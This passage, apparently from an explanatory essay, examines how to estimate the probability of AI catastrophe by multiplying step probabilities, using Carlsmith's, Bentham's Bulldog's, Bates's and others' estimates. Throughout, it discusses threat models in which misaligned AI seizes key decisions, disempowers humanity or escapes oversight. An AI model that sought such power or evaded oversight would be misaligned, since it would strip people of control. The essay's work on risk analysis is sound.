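| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| AI proves unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

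The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes him as writing, "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." He thought his case differed from Silver's because a Trump who had passed the first three steps would very likely pass the rest, while a world with misaligned AI agents and no warning of disaster could still avoid it.

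Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, published that essay in February 2026. He agrees that reasoning in steps is sometimes useful. But he doesn't think that calling a probability conditional makes it conditional, and he accuses the blogger of all three of the errors Yudkowsky described.

Harms first criticizes the blogger's remark about experts who give much higher estimates, which was that on "the outside view" there is considerable uncertainty about many of the steps. Taking the outside view means relying on a general impression of how such things turn out instead of on the details of the case. Harms shows what can happen when someone does this at every step. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing in particular about a distant year such as 2093 might say that a 99% chance of surviving that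 year feels reasonable. But if they give the same answer for all 100 years, the chance of surviving the century is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

In this example, multiplying the steps gives a high probability of catastrophe because survival is the outcome that requires every step to hold. The result also depends heavily on small differences in the yearly estimate. A 5% risk over the century would require a survival probability of about 99.95% per year, and few people can intuitively distinguish that from 99%. The estimate for each year should take earlier survival into account. Humanity would reach 2093 only after living safely alongside superintelligence for 67 years, which would be a strong reason to expect the next year to be safe too.

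The example is less effective as a criticism of the five numbers in the table, because they belong to distinct events rather than arbitrary slices of time, and the blogger gives reasons for each. Harms's criticism of those reasons is stronger. The third survival story assumes that ordinary training has failed to make AI safe. Yet the blogger's reasons for optimism about it include steering the AI's drives with reinforcement learning, in which a system is rewarded for desired behavior, and training it in many environments. These are largely the methods that the story assumes have failed. Harms calls this double counting and suggests merging the two stories into one, with a 91% chance that some alignment method works.

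Merging the two stories doesn't change the total, since 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.09 either way, but it prompts the reader to ask whether the combined 91% is believable. If it isn't, the most likely reason is that the failure of ordinary training should have lowered the figure for the next story. If better methods had a 40% chance of working, instead of 70%, in a world where the ordinary ones had failed, the total would double to 5.2%.

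In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms attacked the second survival story as though it depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model toward answers people rate highly. A commenter said that the blogger meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms checked with the blogger and admitted the error. The correction weakens Harms's case against the second story but strengthens the complaint about double counting, because a broader second story leaves fewer methods for the third.

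Harms applies the blogger's own arithmetic to the near miss. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. The blogger had remarked that five steps at 80% each come to only about one in three, so Harms finds 60% for this outcome wildly overconfident. He thinks governments are more likely to respond to a disaster by taking over the research and racing one another.

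This is the technique Yudkowsky warned about. It splits one event into five and gives each part a middling probability. At 90% each, the five conditions would come to 59%, almost exactly the blogger's 60%. Harms's list is useful because it shows how much that estimate depends on, but it gives no way to decide whether 80% or 90% is nearer the truth. If the near miss has a 33% chance of saving humanity, the total rises from 2.6% to 4.4%. Also using the lower figure for better alignment methods raises it to 8.7%.

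Harms also objects to the reasons given for the last survival story. The blogger thinks that a superintelligence might need to run experiments people would notice, or that no cheap technology can kill everyone. Harms replies that by this point the AI exists and nobody has been alarmed enough to stop it, so it could experiment in plain sight and pay for expensive weapons. This is a fair example of the first error Yudkowsky describes, but correcting it changes the result little. Raising the chance that AI can defeat humanity from 80% to 95% brings the total only to 3.1%.

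Harms mentions other routes to catastrophe, namely people using AI to kill, a single rogue system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of power to AI without any attack. The 2.6% excludes the first because it covers only misaligned AI, and the blogger estimated deliberate misuse separately, at about 8%. The other two are harder to fit into his five stories, and any probability they carry would have to be added.

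The accusation of middling numbers doesn't fit the blogger well. The 30%, 30% and 40% in the middle of the table make his total so low. If he had hedged by putting 50% on each of those, the total would have been 9%, more than three times higher. Reluctance to sound certain could have lowered only the first and last figures, and raising both to 100% gives a total of 3.6%. His estimate is low because he believes three different safeguards will each probably work, so a critic has to show that he is wrong about them.

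Harms recommends replacing the five steps with two questions: whether people will build superintelligence (a near miss might scare them off), and whether things will turn out fine if they do. He separates them because the book's claim is about what happens if someone builds it, so a ban, which MIRI hopes for, would not be evidence against the claim. Harms thinks anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed, and the blogger's numbers imply 2.9% (0.026 / 0.9). Without the hope of a shutdown after a near miss, they would imply 7.2% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8), still far below the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Most of that gap comes from the two alignment figures, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on how to count steps.

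The blogger answered some of these points while Harms was writing. He confirmed Harms's paraphrase of the five steps and conceded that existing models had been less "nice" than lacking in agency, which weakens one of his reasons for trusting ordinary training. His answer to the fallacy charge is still the one he gave at the start, that every figure is conditional. A commenter who had debated the blogger for the program *Doom Debates* wrote that he had warned him about the fallacy during the debate but hadn't managed to pin down what was wrong with the blogger's steps.

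### Mistakes of logic and mistakes of estimation

Some people answer Yudkowsky by joking about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the product rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so any error must be in the probabilities being multiplied or in how someone interprets the product.

Two of the possible errors are logical, and a reader can find them without knowing any psychology. One is to use unconditional probabilities as if they were conditional when the steps aren't independent. The other is to treat the probability of one route to the outcome as the probability of the outcome by any route. Carlsmith avoided the second by calling his 5% a lower bound. Double counting is close to the first, since the estimate is correctly labelled as conditional but some of the reasons for it contradict the condition.

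The rest of the charge is about how people estimate. They may change their minds too little when they imagine something surprising happening, or avoid numbers near 100%. These habits are plausible, but we would need experiments to learn how common and how strong they are. They also don't always lower the result. Take an argument with five steps at 95% and one at 5%, for a true total of 3.9%. Someone who pulls every figure toward the middle, to 85% and 15%, gets 6.7%, because overestimating the one unlikely step raises the total more than underestimating the other five lowers it. Listing many separate routes to a disaster can also inflate its probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* treats this error as the mirror image of the one Yudkowsky describes.

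If someone's probabilities are coherent, dividing a step into smaller ones doesn't change the step's overall probability. If a step has a probability of 90%, the conditional probabilities of its two halves must multiply to 90%, as 95% and about 95% do. Someone who gives 80% to each half has lowered the step to 64% without new information, which contradicts their earlier judgment. Regrouping steps is therefore a useful test, and Harms applies it by merging the two alignment stories. A mismatch means that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but it doesn't show which, and the estimate for the undivided step may be the worse of the two. To justify giving up multi-step estimates entirely, Yudkowsky would need evidence that people forecast better without them.

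## When the steps depend on one another

The first error on Yudkowsky's list is multiplying unconditional probabilities as though they were conditional. The resulting error is largest when the steps have a common cause, a background fact that makes them all likely or all unlikely. Bad weather was a common cause for the commuter because it delayed both the bus and the train. With only two vehicles, it changed the answer from 64 days to 76, but the error can be much larger with five or ten steps.

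### How a common cause changes the total

Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, and the world is either "hard" or "easy" for people trying to prevent the catastrophe. We give each possibility a probability of one half. Every step has a probability of 0.9 in a hard world and 0.3 in an easy one, and the steps are independent within either world. Taken alone, each step has a probability of 0.6, the average of the two.

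Multiplying five 0.6s gives 7.8%. But the world can't be hard for one step and easy for the next, so we have to find the total for each kind of world and then average:

(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = (0.590 + 0.002) / 2 = 0.296.

The true figure is 29.6%, almost four times the naive one. Nearly all of it comes from the hard world, because in the easy world at least one step almost always fails.

The product rule gives the same answer if the probabilities really are conditional. Each step that comes true is evidence that the world is hard. The first step is three times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, so once it has happened, the probability that the world is hard rises from 50% to 75%. The second step then has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which happens to be 0.75 as well. The later steps work the same way:

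| Step | Probability that the world is hard, given the earlier steps | Conditional probability of the step | Running product | Running product with 0.6 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.75 | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.84 | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.88 | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.89 | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The probability of the fifth step rises from 0.6 to 0.89 only because we have learned that the other four came true. A forecaster who thinks only about the fifth step will miss this increase.

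The error depends on the number of steps and on how different the two worlds are. With ten steps, the naive figure is 0.6% and the true figure is 17%. If the probabilities are instead 0.7 in a hard world and 0.5 in an easy one, the true figure for five steps is 10%, not far above the naive 7.8%.

The difficulty of alignment is an obvious candidate for a common cause in AI risk. If alignment is very hard, developers are more likely to build misaligned systems, miss the problem in testing, and fail to correct it after release. The competence of institutions could have a similar effect, because governments and companies that deploy dangerous systems carelessly will probably also ignore early accidents and react slowly to later ones. A third candidate is the power of the systems themselves, since AI far more capable than people expected would be more tempting to use and harder to stop.

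Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so they should already allow for the dependence between steps. For example, his 40% for the fifth step should apply to a world that dangerous AI has already badly damaged, where people have probably been less careful, or faced a harder problem, than we expect today.

Dependence matters just as much when multiplying the chances that several safeguards will fail. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticizes such "linear" models of AI risk and argues that even a person with no reason to favor one probability over another should put the risk higher than it first seems, because of how the layers of protection are related. If the five steps in the example were instead safeguards that each fail 60% of the time, a shared weakness would make all five fail together far more often than the product of their failure rates.

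### Dependence that lowers the total

A common cause can also make one step likely and another unlikely. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the health economist Alex Bates gives the example of whole-brain emulation, or copying a human brain in software. If this is the best way to build human-level AI, alignment might be easy, because the program would simulate human values too.

To put invented numbers on this, suppose emulation has a 50% chance of working. If it works, human-level AI arrives with probability 0.9, and alignment is too hard to solve in time with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.3 and 0.8. The unconditional probabilities are then 0.6 for human-level AI and 0.5 for unsolved alignment, and their product is 30%. The true probability of both is lower:

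(0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 2 = 0.21.

One step can also directly make the next less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that alignment is hard, but it would also frighten governments into acting, and it's not obvious which effect would be stronger. So showing that the steps depend on one another isn't enough to show that the overall estimate is too low.

### Limits that hold whatever the dependence

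Even someone who knows nothing about how the steps are related can put limits on the total. All the steps together can't be more probable than the least probable one. And the chance that at least one step fails can't be greater than the sum of their separate chances of failing. For steps with unconditional probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this gives

1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)] ≤ P(all steps) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ,

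with zero as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative. These are Fréchet's bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, uses a matchbox to illustrate the limits on the probability that two claims are both true. The box has length 1 and holds two broken matches, of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise. Each match's length stands for the probability of one claim, and their overlap stands for the probability of both. The matches' combined length is 1.7, so they have to overlap by at least 0.7 to fit in the box. They can't overlap by more than 0.8, the length of the shorter match.

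The philosopher Ernest Adams applied the lower limit to logical arguments in general. He defined a claim's uncertainty as 1 minus its probability. In a valid argument, where true premises guarantee a true conclusion, the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966, and Edgington credits Adams with recognizing why the result matters. In her example, a student reads that either Dullard or Bright will give the logic lecture, then meets Bright hurrying away and concludes that Dullard is lecturing. If the student is 99% sure of each premise, he should be at least 98% sure of the conclusion.

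When an argument has many premises, each one can be probable even though the conclusion is not. In a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 90% chance of losing, but there is no chance that all ten lose. Adams and Levine show in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that if an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as large as the sum of theirs, up to a maximum of 1, where the conclusion has a probability of zero. They don't assume the premises are independent, because they think independence has to be supported by evidence and not by logic alone. So anyone who multiplies the premises' unconditional probabilities is adding a factual assumption to the argument, usually without stating it.

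To see what the limits can do for an argument about AI, take three conditions that someone could judge separately, again with invented numbers:

- By 2050, AI outperforms people at most important kinds of work: 90%.
- By 2050, nobody has found a reliable way to align such systems: 70%.
- By 2050, no enforceable international limits on AI are in force: 80%.

The chances of failure are 10%, 30% and 20%, which add up to 60%. The probability that all three conditions hold is therefore at least 40%, and at most 70%. Multiplying the three conditions' probabilities gives 50%, which is right if the conditions are independent. Someone who thinks rapid progress would leave too little time for both research and treaties should give a higher estimate, and someone who thinks powerful AI would scare governments into a treaty might give a lower one.

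If the three conditions would be enough for a catastrophe, then the catastrophe is also at least 40% likely, though other routes could take it above 70%. (Some legal scholars would use this upper limit, the probability of the weakest element, as the score for a whole claim.)

The range is often too wide to be useful when the steps are less probable, as with the 0 to 70% for the original four-step argument. It is narrower when they are nearly certain, and multiplying their probabilities then gives an answer near the bottom of the range. If five steps each have a probability of 95%, the probability that all five hold is between 75% and 95%. Multiplying gives 77%, so dependence could raise that figure by up to 18 points but lower it by only about two.

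A range is useful because it shows our uncertainty. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence about AI catastrophe and that policymakers don't have to ask experts for probabilities, since risk analysts have other ways to handle uncertainty. Fréchet's bounds still need a probability for each step, but they don't require a guess about how the steps are related.

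The bounds apply only to unconditional probabilities. Applying them to Carlsmith's six conditional figures would give a range from 0 to 40%, but those figures already account for the dependence between steps, so only their product, 5.1%, is consistent with them. Adams and Levine leave conditional premises out of their theory for a similar reason, noting that products of probabilities can then set the limit instead of sums of uncertainties.

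It can be hard to tell whether someone's probability for a step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But in Carlsmith's fifth step, the damage from the fourth grows until humanity loses control, so the fifth can't happen unless the fourth does. Someone who gives 40% for a step like that almost certainly means 40% if the earlier steps have happened.

### The 1.6% estimate in "Dissolving AI Risk"

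So far each step has had a single probability, but people are often unsure what that probability should be. In an essay, Bates argued that accounting for this uncertainty lowers the estimated risk of AI catastrophe to about 1.6%. The essay was written for a contest that the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, ran to find out whether its own estimates of AI risk were wrong.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, with two changes. They assumed that somebody had already invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, and they left out catastrophes that people cause with AI on purpose. The average answers were these, each conditional on the steps above it:

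| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the means to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
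| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |

For all respondents, the product of the step probabilities is 18.7%. When asked directly for the total, they gave 23.2% on average, so the two figures roughly agree.

Bates then created 5,000 imaginary respondents. For each one, a computer picked an answer to each of the six questions at random from the real answers, which could come from different people, and multiplied the six answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

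Many of the totals are low because a high answer on one step can't make up for a very low answer on another. Four steps at 60% multiply to 13%, and a fifth at 10% lowers the total to 1.3%. A sixth at 100% doesn't raise it. The more steps there are, the greater the chance of drawing at least one very low answer.

The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% becomes 0.25. The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. For estimates of 0.1% and 19.9%, this method gives 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 10%. The 5,000 totals had an arithmetic mean of about 9.7%, so the choice of mean changes the answer sixfold.

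### Which mean to use

Several readers of the essay objected that the arithmetic mean is the right average for a single person's degree of belief. Suppose you think a gamble has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and the two are equally likely. It pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. In 100 such gambles you would expect to win about 25, for a profit of 25 × $80 − 75 × $20 = $500. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 49% is 25%, so if you used it you would correctly accept. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, which would imply a loss of $1,100 over the same 100 gambles and lead you to turn down a good bet.

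For the same reason, we can't use 1.6% to summarize the 5,000 totals if we treat each one as the risk in a world we might live in. Bates found a risk of at least 50% in around 5% of them. Those worlds alone contribute 0.05 × 0.50, or 2.5%, to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

Bates borrowed the sampling method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens in a universe that seems to have room for many. The essay quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's explanation of their answer. Suppose God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations if heads, and none if tails. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone, so an empty sky shouldn't surprise us. The average is misleading here because it is a number of civilizations, and the question is whether there are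 any. With AI risk, the quantity being averaged is already the probability of catastrophe, so if the coin decides whether that probability is 3% or 33%, the overall risk is 18%.

The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining forecasts from different people. If one expert out of ten says 90%, the arithmetic mean can't fall below 9%, even if the other nine have excellent reasons for saying one in a million. The geometric mean gives their very low estimates more influence, but it can also give too much influence to a few careless answers. Leaving out the lowest tenth of the survey answers, along with other outliers, raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%.

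Bates didn't want readers to make too much of the 1.6% and thought the spread of results mattered more than any average. If the world is either very safe or very dangerous, a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither, so it is worth investigating which world we are in. Suppose a homebuyer hears that houses wired by one local electrician have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, while all other houses have a 1% chance. The buyer should find out who did the wiring before buying insurance based on the average risk.

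This is good advice when there is something definite to find out, like the name of the electrician, but it is less clear that the survey shows there is. One respondent might say 50% because alignment is either easy or nearly impossible and we don't know which. Another might say 50% because the outcome depends on luck that no research could predict. Learning more would help only in the first case, but the survey recorded the same number for both. The spread of the 5,000 totals comes from disagreement between people, and it could be much wider or narrower than any one person's uncertainty.

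### What independent sampling assumes

The method takes each answer from a randomly chosen person, so it treats the answers to different questions as unrelated. Bates admits that it is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and the essay uses brain emulation as its example of how a correlation could arise.

Under this assumption, the simulation isn't needed to find the arithmetic mean. For independent quantities, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so multiplying the arithmetic means of the six sets of answers gives 9.7%. Being unsure about each step's probability therefore affects a person's total only when the uncertainties are related. Suppose that in a survey about the five-step argument, half of the respondents answer 90% to every question and the other half answer 30%. Their totals average 29.6%. Shuffling the answers to each question between respondents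 lowers the average to 7.8%, because most of the resulting imaginary respondents think some steps are likely and others unlikely, which none of the original respondents do.

Something similar happened in the actual survey, to a lesser degree. When each person's answers stay together, the arithmetic mean of the totals is about 17%, compared with just under 10% after shuffling. (The comparison is slightly rough because some people skipped questions.) So shuffling lowered the estimate by a little under half, and using the geometric mean then reduced it to a sixth of that lower figure. Without either, the survey gives a figure close to the 18.7% it was supposed to correct.

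Keeping each person's answers together isn't always right, however. People who give high answers throughout may have good reason to think that one underlying fact, such as the difficulty of alignment, affects every step. Or they may be pessimists, in which case the correlation reflects their temperament rather than anything about AI. A better survey could separate these explanations by asking for each step's probability twice, once supposing alignment is hard and once supposing it is easy, and then asking how likely each supposition is.

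## When catastrophe can come about in other ways

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, which is why Carlsmith treated his 5% as a lower bound. A full estimate has to include the other routes and allow for the chance that the argument itself is mistaken.

### Adding up the routes

When two routes can't both happen, we can simply add their probabilities. But routes to AI catastrophe often overlap. A terrorist group might lose control of the AI it is using, and a list with one entry for misuse and another for misalignment would count that disaster twice. To avoid this, we can count route 2 only in the cases where route 1 hasn't happened:

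P(route 1 or route 2) = P(route 1) + P(not route 1) × P(route 2 | not route 1).

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6% and the risk from deliberate misuse at about 8%. Adding them gives 10.6%. If the two are independent, the formula gives 0.026 + 0.974 × 0.08, or 10.4%, so the overlap hardly matters. It matters much more when the risks are larger. Two independent routes at 50% each give 75%, rather than the 100% from adding them.

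*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the routes apart in a different way. It divides permanent losses, such as extinction or the end of human control, according to whether a civilization-scale disaster happens as well:

P(permanent loss) = P(disaster) × P(permanent loss | disaster) + P(permanent loss without a disaster).

The last term includes futures in which people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can't take them back. Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and a 30% chance of leading to permanent loss if it does, and that permanent loss without a disaster has a 2% chance. The total risk of permanent loss is 3% + 2% = 5%, so someone who counted only the risk from disasters would miss two fifths of it.

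Two economists, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add two routes that share their first steps. Both begin when AI can do every economically valuable task better than people (probability p₁) and then takes over the most important decisions, so that humans can no longer interfere (p₂). On one route the AI has the wrong goals from the start (p₃). On the other its goals are right at first, but circumstances change or a hidden mistake comes to light, and nobody can correct the AI (p₄). The total is

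p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The factor (1 − p₃) prevents double counting, because an AI can only go wrong later if it didn't start out wrong. Growiec and Prettner tried several sets of numbers, which they chose themselves to roughly match totals that well-known people have given. Four of the sets work out like this:

| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Wrong from the start | Goes wrong later | Total |
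|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 19% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9% | 10.5% | 20% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% | 23% | 48% |
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 77% | 8% | 85% |

In "Machines of Loving Grace", more than half of the 20% risk of catastrophe comes from AI that people had aligned correctly at first. Scoring only the more familiar route, in which AI is misaligned from the start, would give 9%. Initially aligned AI adds much less to the risk in "Chances Are Slim", because few AI systems in that paper start out with the right goals.

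Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their formula leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which makes its totals too low. But the formula also assumes that an AI in control with the wrong goals always leads to doom, which amounts to including an extra step with a probability of 100%. If that probability were 80%, the total for "Radically Agnostic" would fall from 19% to 15%. So including more routes to catastrophe doesn't necessarily make a formula's total more accurate.

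### If the argument is flawed

Suppose a careful report concludes that a new particle collider has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The theory behind it might be wrong, the model might leave out something important, or somebody might have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If A means that the argument is sound, then

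P(disaster) = P(disaster | A) × P(A) + P(disaster | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The last term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is probably too low. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

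Ord and colleagues apply their formula mainly to very low estimates, where nearly any mistake would mean the true risk is higher. The reverse holds for very high estimates. They expect the formula to make little difference to estimates in between, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%.

That assumes a small chance of a flaw, but the arguments about AI are much less secure than particle physics. Carlsmith gives some probability to the idea that thinking of AI systems as rational agents is "misguided somehow". Suppose an argument about AI has a 20% chance of being badly flawed, and that we would put the risk at 5% if it were. An estimate of 0.01% then rises about a hundredfold, to 1%. An estimate of 5% stays the same, and one of 95% falls to 77%. The 5% estimate would change too if we chose a different risk for a flawed argument.

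Combining this with the separate routes gives the full formula:

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × [P(route 1 | A) + P(route 2 | A) + …] + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A).

The routes inside the brackets must not overlap. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what we would believe if our best argument turned out to be wrong. A second argument helps if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If each of two independent arguments has a 10% chance of being flawed, there is a 1% chance that both are. Arguments about AI risk tend to share assumptions about goals and planning, so a second one usually helps less than this.

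### Soares's and Lifland's objections

Nate Soares reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report and gave his own probabilities for a shorter, three-step version of its argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he puts 85% on AI systems of the dangerous kind becoming feasible by 2070, 95% on safe ones being much harder to build, and 95% on the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Timing explains little of this gap, because Soares's total would still be 59% if he used Carlsmith's 65% for the first step.

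Soares thinks even 77% is too low, partly because he worries that he fell for the multiple-stage fallacy himself. He also expects some catastrophes that don't quite fit the three steps, such as someone accidentally releasing a dangerous system that never looked attractive to deploy.

The risk of catastrophe when a step in the argument fails matters more to someone with a low estimate. Carlsmith gives a 95% chance that at least one of his steps fails, so a 2% risk of catastrophe in those cases would raise his estimate from 5% to almost 7%. Soares gives only a 23% chance, so even a 20% risk in those cases would raise his estimate only from 77% to just under 82%.

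Soares also objects to the direction of the argument. He thinks that most possible futures with advanced AI end in ruin and that avoiding ruin takes a long series of successes. On that view, the argument for survival should be the conjunctive one.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, raised a similar concern. He thinks we should ask how humanity could reach a position in which a catastrophe is very unlikely, whereas Carlsmith's list covers how one might happen. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. Humanity might be in such a position if the main developers agreed to slow down while safer AI systems watched for dangerous ones.

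He gives two reasons why Carlsmith's framing might make the estimate too low. One is the reluctance to give very high probabilities, which Carlsmith had also mentioned. The other is that the steps lead readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, when safety requires that nobody at all deploys a system that takes over. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 64%. (A common cause, such as a shared safety method, could make this lower.)

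Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would make the task too broad, since it would bring in human misuse of AI, disappointing but survivable futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it was important to ask whether the world would reach a state where nobody deploys such systems. Lifland answered that even a report limited to obvious catastrophes has to consider which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

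Lifland's own probabilities for the six steps were 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way at 35% to 40%. So other routes added only five to ten percentage points, and most of his disagreement with Carlsmith was about the six steps.

### Survival stories

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual method around and ask what could save humanity. They describe four survival stories:

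1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They picture these as slices of Swiss cheese, a common image in accident research. Each slice is a layer of protection with holes in it, and disaster happens only if something passes through all of them. Like Bentham's Bulldog, they multiply the chances that each story fails. They calculate the result for several imaginary people, whose figures here are the chances that each story succeeds if the ones above it have failed:

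| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their estimates for any one story differ only by a factor of nine. Someone who gives each story between 5% and 25% gets a total anywhere from 32% to 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues put the lower end at about 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.)

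These totals aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years instead of the period up to 2070. "Destroyed" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future where people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, someone would need to be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will work to keep the total risk below 5%, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. They consider that a lot of confidence, given the many problems they find with both stories. But the calculation doesn't show that 75% is unreasonable. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, was 91% confident in alignment alone.

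Their method also changes the starting point. As Vredenburgh (2025) describes it in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a decision-maker first assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then considers how humanity might be saved. This matters because people forget things, and whatever they forget counts toward safety if it is missing from Carlsmith's list but toward destruction if it is missing from a list of survival stories. If people forgot nothing, the starting point should make no difference, since the probabilities of survival and destruction must add up to 100%.

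### Upper and lower bounds

Leonard Dung, a philosopher who has published a multi-step argument of his own, combines the two methods: listing routes to catastrophe and listing survival stories. Both lists are probably incomplete, so the first gives a lower bound on the risk and the second gives an upper bound.

His example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. None can take over because the others would stop it. Something similar may explain why no human has destroyed humanity. No one person is powerful enough, and large groups that wanted to would struggle to coordinate. In this story, AI hasn't hit a plateau, and the systems don't need to be aligned or under human oversight.

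We could add a fifth story called "anything else", but Dung doesn't think this solves the problem. The list would then be logically complete, but nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of something they haven't thought of. Similarly, if someone estimated the chance that oversight works without having rival AI systems in mind, stretching the definition of oversight to include them doesn't correct the estimate.

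Comparing the two bounds can also reveal mistakes, because the lower bound should never be higher than the upper bound. Carlsmith's original six steps give at least 5.1%, while Bentham's Bulldog's survival stories give at most 2.6% for misaligned AI. These bounds can't both be right. One of the numbers may be wrong, or one of the survival stories may not guarantee survival, which the upper bound requires. For example, Bentham's Bulldog counts a world without superintelligent agents as safe, but in Carlsmith's argument many weaker systems might take over together.

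In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept "in principle" that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to add a fifth story in which many AI systems compete. If that story had a 20% chance of success after the other four had failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's total from 6.25% to 5%. The reduction could be smaller if the AI systems fought instead of bargaining, or if alignment made systems less powerful and so left the misaligned ones more capable.

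But they doubt the missing stories make much difference, and compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and estimate the chance of each. You may have missed a reason, so strictly speaking your estimate is only an upper bound on the chance that your friend comes. But if your friend doesn't come, the reason will probably be on your list.

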